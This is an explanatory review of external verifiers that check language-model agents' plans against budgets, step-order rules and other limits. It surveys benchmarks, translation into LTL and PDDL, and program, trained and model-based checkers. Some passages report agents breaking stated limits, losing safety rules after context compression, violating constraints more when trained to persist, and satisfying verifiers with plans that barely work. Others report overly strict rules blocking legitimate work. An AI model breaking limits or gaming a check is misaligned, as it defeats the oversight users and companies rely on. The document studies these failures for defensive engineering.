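# External verifiers for language-model planners: enforcing limits the planner was not trained to respect

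## What an external verifier is and why a planner may need one

An external verifier is a component that checks a proposed plan against a limit before anyone carries out the plan. It is separate from the planner, which is now often a large language model, a program trained on text that can also choose and order actions. Engineers add a verifier when a plan must respect a limit, such as a spending cap or a required order of steps, and they cannot rely on the model to respect it. Often nobody trained the model to do so, because the limit applies only to a single company or even a single request.

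For example, someone might ask a software agent to book four days in Lisbon for at most $2,000. The agent searches for flights and hotels and drafts a list of bookings. Before the agent buys anything, a short program adds up the prices and rejects the list if the total is over $2,000. The agent then drafts another list.

### The parts of the system

The agent in this example is the *planner*, meaning any language model or search procedure that proposes plans. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions that the planner proposes before anyone carries it out. A *constraint* is a limit that a plan must keep however well it does the task, so a $2,300 itinerary breaks the cap even if it is excellent in every other way. The program that adds up the total is the *verifier*, a component, separate from the planner, that accepts, rejects or scores a plan against a constraint.

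A plan that violates a *hard constraint* is unacceptable, whereas one that violates a *soft constraint* loses points but can make up for them with other merits. The same limit can be treated either way. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 800 travel-planning tasks scored by a rule-based program, gives a plan 1 for staying within budget, 0.37 for going 25% over and 0.14 for going 50% over. But its headline figure counts a task as solved only when the plan scores 1 on every check that applies, so a plan that goes over budget by any amount fails.

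A verifier can err by accepting a plan that breaks the constraint or by rejecting one that complies. Suppose a planner proposes 100 itineraries and 40 of them exceed the $2,000 cap. If the verifier accepts 2 of those 40, its *false acceptance rate* is 5%. If it rejects 6 of the 60 compliant ones, its *false rejection rate* is 10%. A *sound verifier* never accepts a plan that breaks the constraint as written. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that rejects every itinerary is sound. And if the written constraint covers only listed prices, a sound verifier can accept a trip that goes over $2,000 once the hotel adds city tax at the desk.

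### When checking is easier than planning

The case for a separate verifier rests largely on the fact that checking a plan takes less work than finding one. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that maps a state and an action to the next state, an initial state, and a set of goal states G. A plan is a sequence of n actions that leads from the initial state to some state in G. A program can check a plan by applying T n times and testing the constraint on the states along the way, but a planner has to search for one. If ten actions are available at every step, there are 10¹⁴ sequences of fourteen steps. A good planner can rule out most of them without examining each one, but that still takes more work than the fourteen applications of T needed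 to check a single plan.

A verifier can provide a guarantee that a language model lacks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, note that language models are not guaranteed to produce only valid plans, or to find a plan whenever one exists. They dealt with the first problem by checking every plan with VAL, an established sound validation tool, and discarding those that failed. One of the valid plans, from GPT-5, had 1,729 steps. The second problem remains, because a filter cannot supply a plan that the planner never proposed. In a *generate-and-test loop*, best known from the LLM-Modulo framework, the planner replaces or revises rejected plans until one passes or the budget runs out.

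For some limits, checking a plan is about as hard as finding one. To confirm that a trip is the cheapest possible, the checker has to know what every alternative would have cost. Vague limits are hard to check because someone or something has to interpret them. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated business workflows, gives the example of insurance rules that depend on whether an exception is "material". If the interpreter and the system being checked are both language models with similar leanings, they may make the same mistake and agree.

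The checker also needs T to predict an action's consequences, but T may be random or partly hidden. Aghzal and colleagues mention text-adventure games in which the action "go down" moves the player down only 75% of the time. If the attempts are independent, a plan that relies on three such moves unfolds as written about 42% of the time, so a checker that simulates one outcome examines only one of several possible runs. Similarly, a travel fare can change between the quote and the purchase.

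If someone has written down the whole problem formally, a conventional planning program may be able to solve it without a language model. The programs that Corrêa and colleagues used as baselines typically solve tasks within seconds on one processor core. A language-model planner with a verifier therefore seems most useful when the limit is easy to state exactly but the rest of the task is not, as in planning a trip under a budget.

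### Checking a whole plan or one action at a time

Many safeguards for AI agents check each action as it comes up. Kurady and colleagues show how this can miss a violation. For example, a purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $100 per purchase without approval, and up to $250 per day. If it makes three $90 purchases, each passes the $100 check, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. A more accurate per-purchase checker would not help, because the violation depends on the day's total.

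A running total would block the third purchase, which is probably good enough for office supplies. On a trip, however, the agent may by then have bought a non-refundable outbound flight and a hotel, leaving too little for the flight home. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a study of multi-day trip planning, attributes the difficulty of an established travel benchmark to dependencies like this, where the days share one budget and early choices can leave no feasible plan for later days. A verifier that checks the whole plan before the first purchase catches the problem while the agent can still change the plan without losing money.

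The check also has to cover the final version of the plan. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in five years. The check runs when the file shows $210,000 and correctly passes the account. A later document adds $75,000, but the check doesn't run again, so the account goes through without a manager's review despite $285,000 of losses. The same thing can happen when a planner revises an approved itinerary and the new version isn't checked.

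Per-action checks have the advantage that they can use what has actually happened so far, whereas a whole-plan check relies on predicted prices and effects. When those predictions are unreliable, it makes sense to run both kinds of check. Kurady and colleagues offer worked examples but no experiments, so they show that such violations can get past step-by-step checks but not how often this happens in practice.

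### How often planners break limits

A verifier would add little if planners reliably kept the limits in their instructions. Language models have become better at planning in general. Corrêa and colleagues tested planners on 360 new tasks from eight standard domains and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Those tasks had no constraints beyond the ordinary rules of each domain, so they did not test whether planners keep additional limits.

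*LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, October 2025) tested the effect of adding constraints to planning problems. It computes a shortest plan for a problem, then adds constraints that this plan breaks while keeping the problem solvable. The constraints are temporal: a condition must hold always, at some point, at most once, or before or after another condition. In one grid-world puzzle, the agent has to reach a red ball, which takes 4 actions without constraints. When a green door must stay locked throughout and a purple box must end up in a particular room after a visit to another, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

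The models received the problems in plain English. A program then simulated each plan step by step, rejected it if an action was impossible or a constraint failed, and compared the length of valid plans with the optimum, which took a full-scale solver to find. The test covered five reasoning models (DeepSeek R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking) and four without explicit reasoning (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode). In Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, o3 found an optimal plan in 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. Across the five environments, most models failed to produce a valid plan of any length for most ten-constraint problems. Among the four models without explicit reasoning, GPT-4.1 did best, and the other three produced no optimal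 plan for any problem with more than one constraint.

These scores reflect other errors as well as disobedience. R1 ignored the instruction about the purple box, but o3 failed the same puzzle by trying to pick up a box it was not facing. Added constraints also lengthen the shortest plan, which may explain part of the decline, and each data point rests on only 30 runs. In addition, the verifier sometimes checked a guess at the model's plan, because the program replaced any action that did not fit the required format with the legal action spelled most similarly. This happened at least once in 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plans for the warehouse puzzle Sokoban with ten constraints and thinking turned on.

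*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) tests planners that learn of a limit only by breaking it. Its 307 household tasks come with hidden world constraints on what is available ("there is no iron at home") and hidden user constraints that reflect preferences, such as a worry about tools that generate high heat. In the main setting, a task has on average about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints. The model proposes a plan, language-model judges identify the violations, and a simulated user reveals only the constraints the plan violated before the model tries again. The run ends when a plan violates no constraints, when the turns run out, or after two consecutive turns without a new violation, a sign that the model is repeating old ones.

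The planner is not at fault for a first violation here, since nobody had stated the limit, so repeated violations are more informative. In the table, the valid plan rate is the share of tasks that ended with a plan that met every constraint. Accuracy also requires an average score of at least 4 out of 5 from three judges on each of four qualities, including safety and whether the plan would do the job.

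| Model | Accuracy | Valid plan rate | Repeated world violations per task | Repeated user violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.75% | 89.58% | 0.199 | 0.195 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 61.89% | 85.34% | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.32% | 90.23% | 0.065 | 0.391 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 42.35% | 67.75% | 0.971 | 0.355 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 35.53% | 76.97% | 0.464 | 0.895 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 34.53% | 91.21% | 0.124 | 0.251 |
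| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.32% | 83.71% | 0.114 | 0.537 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.92% | 80.13% | 0.150 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.26% | 73.62% | 0.296 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.38% | 82.35% | 0.242 | 0.614 |

Every model sometimes broke limits again after the simulated user had stated them, and about 18% of runs ended early for that reason. Forgetting explains part of this. When Liu and colleagues appended all the revealed constraints to the prompt at every turn, valid plan rates typically rose by 5 to 15 points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models. The gap between compliance and quality was clearest for Gemini-3.1-Pro, which reached a compliant plan on 91% of tasks but a plan that was both compliant and good on only 35%. The second figure approximates a safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly with no violation, and suggests that a planner can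 satisfy a verifier with plans that barely work. The violation counts depend on language-model judges, which make mistakes too.

Newer scores on LexiCon and AdaPlanBench do not appear to be public, so the published results probably understate what the latest models can do. Other tests from 2026 suggest that the problem is smaller now but persists. In Qi and colleagues' travel tasks, the instructions stated the budget and told the agent to respect it. GPT-5.6, the only closed frontier model among the fifteen tested, did best, failing the budget check on 5.3% of the tasks where that check applied. The worst model, Qwen3-Next-80B, failed on 56.7%.

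Long tasks add another risk, because agents periodically compress their working record to save space and can lose a limit when they do. *Governance Decay* (2026) measured this in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, partly with arbitrary company rules that a model has no other reason to follow. Compression reduced compliance by 62 percentage points for a ban on emailing outside the company and by 67 for a ban on emails in languages other than English. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a related failure, in which earlier safety limits stop governing a task after the agent resumes it, at a rate of 11.5% on GPT-5.5. A remedy that restored the lost limits and also ran a fixed, rule-based audit before execution eliminated the failure on that model. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two measures, but a verifier that keeps its own copy of a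 limit still has it after the planner's record is compressed.

### What a verifier needs

A verifier first needs a correct statement of the limit. If the purchasing agent's employer writes down the $100 rule but omits the daily cap, even a perfect program will approve all three purchases. Much of the difficulty is in translating ordinary language into a form a program can check.

A verifier also needs enough information about the plan's effects. Qi and colleagues can price every itinerary exactly because they built a synthetic database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars whose details never change. Verifiers in real systems have less information. Kurady and colleagues point out that when a workflow deletes evidence instead of marking it as set aside, no later check can recover the true figure, and that a daily total is of little use if one buyer's purchases are recorded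 under several accounts.

Finally, the planner must be able to propose a compliant plan. With ten constraints in Blocksworld, a verifier that required optimal plans would have rejected every plan o3 produced. Sometimes no compliant plan exists, and the planner should refuse. On 267 deliberately impossible travel tasks, a third of them with budgets below the lowest achievable cost, GPT-5.6 declined and named the correct reason 97.0% of the time, against 23.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Training agents to keep going can make refusing harder. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models long operations tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking a documented constraint, and found that greater persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. A sound verifier with the right information would have blocked those violations, but the tasks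 would have stayed unfinished. A persistent planner might well have used up its budget on plans that could never pass.

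## Writing the limit so that it can be checked

An airline might tell its customer-service agent to "never change a booking before the customer's identity is confirmed." A new employee would understand this well enough, but a verifier can't apply it until someone has decided which actions change a booking, which action confirms an identity, and what "before" means in a list of steps.

### From a sentence to a rule

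Suppose the agent can look up a booking, ask security questions, change a flight, cancel a ticket and update the email address on a booking. The airline labels flight changes and cancellations as *change*, and the security questions as *confirm*. For a plan with actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the instruction becomes the condition that every step aᵢ labelled *change* has an earlier step aⱼ (j < i) labelled *confirm*. A program can check this by reading the plan once from start to finish and recording whether it has passed a *confirm* step.

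This already differs slightly from the original sentence. When the agent plans, nobody knows whether the customer will answer the questions correctly. The verifier can confirm that the questions come first, but the airline must also make the run stop if the answers are wrong.

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. Temporal logic was the most common formal basis among the 38 studies that Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. The airline's rule needs only two LTL operators. G p means that p holds at every step, and p U q ("p until q") means that q happens at some step and p holds at every step before it. LTL originally described systems that run forever. Plans end, so Dantas and colleagues use LTLf, a variant for finite sequences in which an event that must eventually happen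 has to happen by the plan's last step.

A natural first attempt at the airline's rule is (¬change) U confirm, or "no change until a confirmation". It is almost right. But U requires the confirmation to happen, so a verifier would reject a plan that only looks up a departure time. The correct rule also allows plans that change nothing:

((¬change) U confirm) ∨ G(¬change)

Slips of this kind are easy to make. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), a system for everyday planning described below, gives a template for strict order. Its example, G(¬brown U mix), forbids browning the meatballs before mixing the ingredients. The outer G reapplies the condition at every step. This works if "mix" stays true once the ingredients are mixed. If "mix" is true only at the moment of mixing, the verifier rejects a plan to mix and then brown, because the formula requires another mixing before the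 browning.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input format for conventional planning programs, offers another way to write the rule. A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions, each with preconditions and effects, and a problem file gives the starting state and the goal. An engineer can add a fact, "identity confirmed", that is false at the start. The security questions make it true, and every change requires it:

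```
(:action change-flight
  :parameters (?c - customer ?b - booking)
  :precondition (identity-confirmed ?c)
  :effect (changed ?b))
```

A plan that changes a flight too early now contains an impossible step, so a standard validator such as VAL rejects it. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* for the rule "You must visit the corridor before the pantry" in a game about finding a coin. They added a fact that records the visit to the corridor and blocked the move into the pantry until that fact was true. The coin is in the pantry, next to the room where the player starts, so the rule lengthens the shortest plan from two actions to four.

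Three plans show what the airline's rule does and doesn't catch.

| Plan | Written rule | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Ana's booking; ask Ana the security questions; change Ana's flight | Passes | Kept |
| Look up Ana's booking; change Ana's flight; ask Ana the security questions | Fails | Broken |
| Ask Ana the security questions; change Ana's flight; change Ben's flight | Passes | Broken |

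In the last plan, the agent confirms another customer's identity instead of Ben's. The airline can fix this by writing one copy of the rule for each customer or, in PDDL, by adding a precondition that the booking belongs to the customer whose identity the agent confirmed. The repaired rule still lets the agent replace the email address on Ben's booking, because the airline never labeled that action as a change.

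### A sound verifier with the wrong rule

A sound verifier guarantees only that the plans it accepts satisfy the constraint as written. With the airline's first rule, it would accept every plan like the last one in the table. If the agent proposes 1,000 plans in a week that all satisfy the written rule, and 30 of them change the booking of someone whose identity nobody checked, the log will show no violations.

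Dantas and colleagues call this the false-assurance problem and trace it to faulty translation from ordinary language. It can leave the airline worse off than with no verifier, if managers see a clean log and stop reviewing conversations by hand. Customers complain when an overly strict rule makes the agent refuse legitimate requests, so such rules tend to be discovered sooner than overly loose ones, which may go unnoticed until someone exploits them. It is therefore worth testing a new rule on plans that should fail.

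### How often language models translate correctly

Few people who set limits can write LTL or PDDL, so a language model does the translation in many systems. The best-known measurement of how well models do this is *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024), a benchmark of 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problem files. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A model receives the description and the domain file and must write the problem file.

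Scoring this is difficult because many different files can describe the same problem. Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that turns the model's file and the reference file into graphs of objects and facts. It adds any unstated goal facts that must hold anyway, then tests whether the two graphs match. They proved that the graphs match if and only if the files describe equivalent problems.

Without examples, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL files 96.1% of the time and solvable ones 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of its files described the right problem. So for about 70 of every 100 descriptions, a planning program could have produced a correct plan for the wrong task. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, had the best result, 34.2%, after the researchers trained it on the benchmark's examples. The other models were o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2.

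These figures somewhat understate the models' understanding. Many errors came from adding object types that the domain file did not use, which the models probably learned to do from other PDDL code, and accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored types. The benchmark also tests descriptions of starting states and goals, not rules about the order of steps. The models all date from 2024, but Dantas and colleagues, who searched the literature in May 2026, still relied on the same two percentages when they called specification the bottleneck.

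Huang and colleagues tested newer models on their benchmark, CoPE, which adds a hand-written, one-sentence constraint to each of 100 block-stacking problems and 100 coin-finding problems. The model writes either a plan or PDDL from which a conventional program makes the plan. VAL then checks the plan against a correct PDDL version of the problem. The table gives the percentage of block-stacking problems with a correct plan, first without the constraint and then with it. In the rows marked "edited", the model first wrote the problem without the constraint, then edited the file to add it, and had up to three tries at fixing any reported errors. PDDL3 is a later version of PDDL with its own syntax for constraints.

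| Method | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan | 98 → 59 | 91 → 54 | 92 → 48 | 61 → 28 |
| PDDL in one pass | 97 → 60 | 69 → 40 | 65 → 39 | 16 → 16 |
| PDDL, edited | 97 → 76 | 75 → 56 | 66 → 44 | 27 → 24 |
| PDDL3, edited | 100 → 74 | 61 → 39 | 73 → 43 | 33 → 24 |

Gemini-3-Flash translated the ordinary problems almost perfectly, but adding a one-sentence constraint lowered its score by 37 points when it wrote everything in one pass. Having it add the constraint in a separate edit recovered a good part of the loss. PDDL3's special syntax didn't help, and models made more syntax errors in it, perhaps because they had seen less of it in training. Models fixed many of the syntax errors when shown the error messages. Most of the remaining errors were errors of meaning, such as leaving out a fact the constraint needed,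 and these produce no error message.

Familiar vocabulary also seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced every name in the block-stacking problems with a meaningless placeholder, translation into PDDL held up on problems without constraints, but scores on problems with constraints fell by two thirds or more. A company whose rules are full of internal codes may have the same problem.

Gemini-3-Flash's 76% result depends on more than whether it translated the limit correctly. The model also had to write the whole domain, which an engineer could write once and reuse. Two of the four types of constraint changed the starting state or the goal, so they weren't limits in the sense used here. A wrong translation can also produce a correct plan by luck, which would inflate the 76%. Huang and colleagues found no such cases in 20 samples and called the rate negligible, but that finding is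 compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%.

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rule translation on its own, which is closer to the airline's problem. A small model, LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned for the task, translated 36 rules written by user-study participants into LTL. The paper reports 83.12% accuracy, but this figure is the average character-edit similarity between the model's formulas and a researcher's. Formulas with similar text can have opposite meanings. G(¬backyard) means "never be in the backyard" and G(backyard) means "always be in the backyard", but they differ by one character in twelve and would score about 92%.

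The list of errors is more useful than the score. The model got every temporal operator right. It used a wrong name for an event or fact in 13 instances, added unnecessary words to names in four, and left out a logical connective in four. One of those omissions changed a rule to give the cook a snack during the cooking into a rule to give the cook a snack at any time.

The effect of a wrong name in a formula depends on where it occurs. If the airline's formula uses a name for the identity check that never appears in a plan, the verifier rejects every plan that changes a booking, and someone will soon notice. If the wrong name is the one for changes, the verifier never counts any step as a change and passes every plan. A program can prevent both errors by comparing each name in the formula with the list of names that plans can contain. Lee and colleagues propose something similar as a future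 improvement to U-Define.

### Letting users write and correct the rules

Since models mistranslate, it makes sense to show users the result and let them correct it. VeriPlan does this for rules it extracts from the user's request. GPT-4 finds the constraints in the request, fits each one to a template, such as a fixed time or a strict order, and writes it in LTL. The system then translates the formula back into English, and the user either accepts it or asks for another translation. The user also sets how strictly the system enforces each rule, using a slider. A model checker, a program that searches every state of a system for violations, then checks GPT-4's proposed plan. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 tries again, up to three attempts in all.

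U-Define, the successor to that system, drops the sliders and has users type their constraints directly, marking each one as hard or soft. A model checker handles the hard constraints, and a language-model judge handles the soft ones, giving the plan one to five stars and an explanation.

The VeriPlan study and the main U-Define study each had twelve participants, who worked on tasks such as escorting hospital patients, cooking a dinner with several dishes or planning a wedding. Each person tried the full system and three reduced versions, then rated them on seven-point scales. The table shows where the full system scored significantly higher. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two versions were equal. A dash means no significant difference.

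| Full system compared with | Perceived performance | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPlan without sliders | – | p = .047 | – |
| VeriPlan without rule correction | p = .0011 | p = .009 | p = .007 |
| VeriPlan with no checking at all | p = .0013 | p = .0257 | p = .0101 |
| U-Define with soft constraints only | – | – | – |
| U-Define with hard constraints only | – | p = .0074 | p = .0413 |
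| U-Define with no constraint features | p = .0037 | p = .0003 | p = .0052 |

People want to be able to correct the rules a verifier checks. When VeriPlan's users couldn't correct them, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their constraints. One of the five pointed out that if the constraints were wrong, users would have to check every plan by hand anyway.

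The case for the model checker is weaker than the table might suggest. People rated U-Define about as highly when it had only soft constraints and a language-model judge as when it also had the model checker. The model checker did reduce the number of times they had to go back and fix constraints (p = .0176), but each check took about three minutes, which discouraged people from experimenting. Both papers report what users thought of the plans and give no count of how many final plans broke a rule, so neither shows that the systems improved compliance.

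Both systems plan in ordinary English, so GPT-4 also has to translate each plan into the model checker's language before the check. Users never see this second translation. In a test of three plans, U-Define converted a step for dicing tomatoes and basil into one for mixing. Even a sound model checker can miss a violation if it receives the wrong plan. Misread rules or missed violations frustrated six of the twelve U-Define users, and one called a repeated miss on a single hard rule "a deal breaker". An agent that writes its plan as a list of exact commands, as the airline's does, doesn't need this translation.

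Reading a rule back in English can hide errors in the formula. "No change until the identity is confirmed" fairly describes both the faulty and the correct formula for the airline's rule, so a user would probably approve either. But the verifier would accept a plan that only looks up a departure time under one formula and reject it under the other. Showing users a few short plans with the verifier's verdicts would probably catch such errors.

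The two studies don't settle whether people should set strictness with a number. U-Define replaced the sliders on the grounds that numeric weights confuse users, and four of VeriPlan's twelve participants said they couldn't tell what a given percentage would do. But ten of the twelve said the sliders helped them express their needs, and removing the sliders lowered usefulness ratings. No version in the U-Define study had sliders, so nobody has compared the two designs directly. VeriPlan's sliders were also unusual in that a lower setting made the system less likely to check the rule at all. As a way of negotiating, one participant chose 70% for the rule that patients must not move without an escort, and so accepted some chance that the system would skip it.

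Lee and colleagues also asked six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, to use U-Define on tasks from their own work, without a comparison version. The professionals relied mostly on hard constraints and rated the system's performance lower than the general users had, probably because many of their rules did not fit LTL. LTL is well suited to a rule like "Paint the walls before installing the toilet", but a $3,500 budget requires adding up costs, and a permit that takes a month to arrive requires tracking dates. A few lines of ordinary code can check a budget, so a practical system probably needs to support several ways of writing rules and clearly show any part it cannot check.

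Some errors came from meanings the professionals took for granted. The system treated a year as twelve months when a university program manager meant the nine-month academic year. All six also struggled to recall and enter the many rules they normally follow out of habit. Five suggested templates for recurring rules, and some wanted the system to save a finished set of rules for the next project.

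## Choosing a verifier: program, trained scorer or language model

A short program can enforce a $2,000 travel budget. Nobody can write one for the rule "pick a hotel that suits my elderly parents", but a language model can assess a plan against it. Engineers can also train a smaller model on examples of good and bad plans to score new ones. The table compares the three kinds of verifier.

| | Program | Trained scorer | Language model |
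|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A list of exact actions, a formal rule and a description of what each action does | The request and the plan in a fixed format | The rule, the plan and any context, as text |
| Limits it can express | Order, totals, permissions and anything else that someone can define exactly | Whatever the labelled plans illustrate | Anything that someone can put into words |
| Guarantee | Can be sound for the rule as written | None beyond its record on test plans | None beyond its record on test plans |
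| Main cost | Writing the rules and describing the actions | Collecting or making labelled plans | A model call for every check |
| Typical error | Applying a rule that is too narrow or too broad | Misjudging plans unlike those in its training | Slips in timing and arithmetic; unreliable verdicts on hard plans |

### Programs that simulate plans or check rules

VAL, the validator that Corrêa and colleagues used, is a typical program of this kind. It simulates the plan, checks whether the plan reaches the goal, and reports the first impossible action, if any, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes.

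A sound program gives the same protection with a bad planner as with a good one. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stacks blocks from GPT-4's plans. A validator passes only plans that follow the rules and reach the goal, so the robot never executes an invalid plan, however many invalid plans GPT-4 proposes.

The guarantee holds only if the program's description of the world is accurate. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's whole plan before any tool runs, can enforce limits on the order of steps, on relations between values and on where data may go. Its proofs assume that every tool behaves as described, so an unexpected charge like the hotel's city tax could still break a budget. Soteria also relies on automated theorem provers, which sometimes fail to reach an answer. When that happens, a system must reject the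 plan to stay sound, even though the plan may be compliant.

A program also checks only what its rules cover. *SAGE* (2026) placed a rule-based gate between language-model planners and a robot. Across four models and 38 tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions that were impossible when the planner proposed them, such as putting an object into a closed container. The gate used no tokens, the units of text that language-model providers usually charge for. In a separate test on 305 household tasks, the gate made plans more valid but no more likely to achieve what the user wanted.

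For limits that a company sets itself, someone has to write the rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for this purpose. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to test and a response. The purchasing agent's $100 limit would look roughly like this:

```
rule @ask_about_large_purchase
trigger purchase
check price_over(100)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A programmer or a language model writes `price_over` as a short Python function. Such functions can read the record of the agent's earlier steps, so a rule could also enforce the $250 daily limit. When a rule is triggered, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask a person, run a fixed action or have the agent's own model reconsider. It checks each action just before it happens, so it would still block only the third $90 purchase. Similar rules could check every step of a plan in advance, provided the program can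 predict what each step will do.

The checks add very little time to a run. Testing the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while runs lasted about 10 seconds for household robots and 25 seconds for programming agents.

Wang and colleagues tested the robots on dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of these instructions, depending on which of ten types of hazard they involved. With hand-written rules, it carried out none of them, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the zero rate mainly shows that the rules covered this benchmark.

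The programming test gives a better idea of false alarms. Given 750 risky requests, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, or about one in six. These included all 24 programs flagged for unsafe ways of loading data.

Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some of the rules covered only the files in the examples o1 had seen, and one banned a robot from pouring anything, which would stop it from watering a plant. For the robots, the paper reports that o1's rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but it also gives that figure as their precision and lists a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the rules may have missed about 4% of those cases or about 29%.

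### Scorers trained on labelled plans

Some planning errors are hard to anticipate with a rule. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that produces a poster and a chart, then sends each image to the tool meant for the other. Every step sounds sensible, and the mistake shows only in the connections between steps.

The verifier represents the plan as a graph. Each point is one use of a tool and the planner's description of that step, and the arrows show the order of the steps and how they depend on each other. A graph neural network, a model that passes information along the arrows, combines the graph with the user's request and gives the whole plan a score between 0 and 1. It also estimates the risk that each step uses the wrong tool and, for each arrow, the risk that a step is missing between the two it connects.

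Few datasets mark where a bad plan went wrong, so Hao and colleagues made bad plans from correct ones by swapping in a different tool, deleting steps or merging several steps into one. The damaged plans still connect tools with compatible inputs and outputs, so a compatibility check would pass them. Each change has a penalty, and the network learns to give a plan with total penalty c a score of e^(−c/k), where k is a constant. An undamaged plan therefore has a target score of 1, and a plan whose penalty equals k has a target of about 0.37.

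Hao and colleagues then compared all three kinds of verifier on four sets of 500 test tasks. In the results below, GPT-4o wrote each plan in a single attempt, and the system could revise it once in response to the check. Each figure is the percentage of final plans whose tools and connections exactly matched a reference plan.

| Check | AI workflows | Multimedia | Daily life | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
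| None | 34.2 | 49.6 | 72.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o reviews its own plan | 31.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o compares the plan with the request | 34.0 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 26.5 |
| Program checks that connected tools are compatible | 34.8 | 51.6 | 72.8 | 42.4 |
| Trained scorer | 43.8 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 42.8 |

The language-model checks made the plans for daily-life tasks much worse. The revised plans still used the right tools about 97% of the time, but many of the connections between the tools were now wrong. The program didn't make plans worse, but it helped much on only one set of tasks, because a plan can connect compatible tools and still be wrong. The trained scorer did best throughout, although its lead over the program on UltraTool was tiny.

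The scorer had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from up to 3,000 correct plans for the same kind of task, while the other checks had no such training. Exact matching also counts a workable plan as wrong if it differs from the reference plan. The planners ran on GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, both now well behind the best models.

A scorer that scores steps mostly in isolation can be worse than no verifier. When Hao and colleagues removed the part of their scorer's network that passes information between connected steps, accuracy on AI workflows with their strongest planner fell to 33.0%, below the 41.2% that planner achieved without a verifier.

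GNNVerifier estimates whether a plan looks right for the request, not whether it stays within a limit. Engineers can't tell from a score of 0.9 whether a trip costs less than $2,000. A program that adds up the prices would be a better verifier for that cap than a scorer trained on labelled plans, because the easiest way to label the plans would be to run that same program. Trained scorers make more sense for limits that people can recognise in examples but can't define. Even then, they may fail on unfamiliar tools, and a planner that searches for high scores may find bad plans that they rate highly.

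### Language models that read the rule

A language model can apply a rule without programming or training. In *GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026), a language model scores each candidate plan from 0 to 100 for its chance of success and its adherence to the constraints. The system typically compares two to four candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. This suits soft constraints better than hard ones, because a plan that exceeds a spending cap can still win if the alternatives score lower.

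Early hopes for using a language model as the verifier rested on the idea that checking would be easier than planning for models, as it is for ordinary programs. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. These were the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph colouring (giving connected points different colours), Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld (the same puzzle as Blocksworld with disguised names).

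GPT-4 proposed an answer, then checked it under a separate prompt. If the answer failed the check, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, a sound program checked the answer and returned only whether it was right.

| Problem | One attempt, no check | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% |
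| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% |

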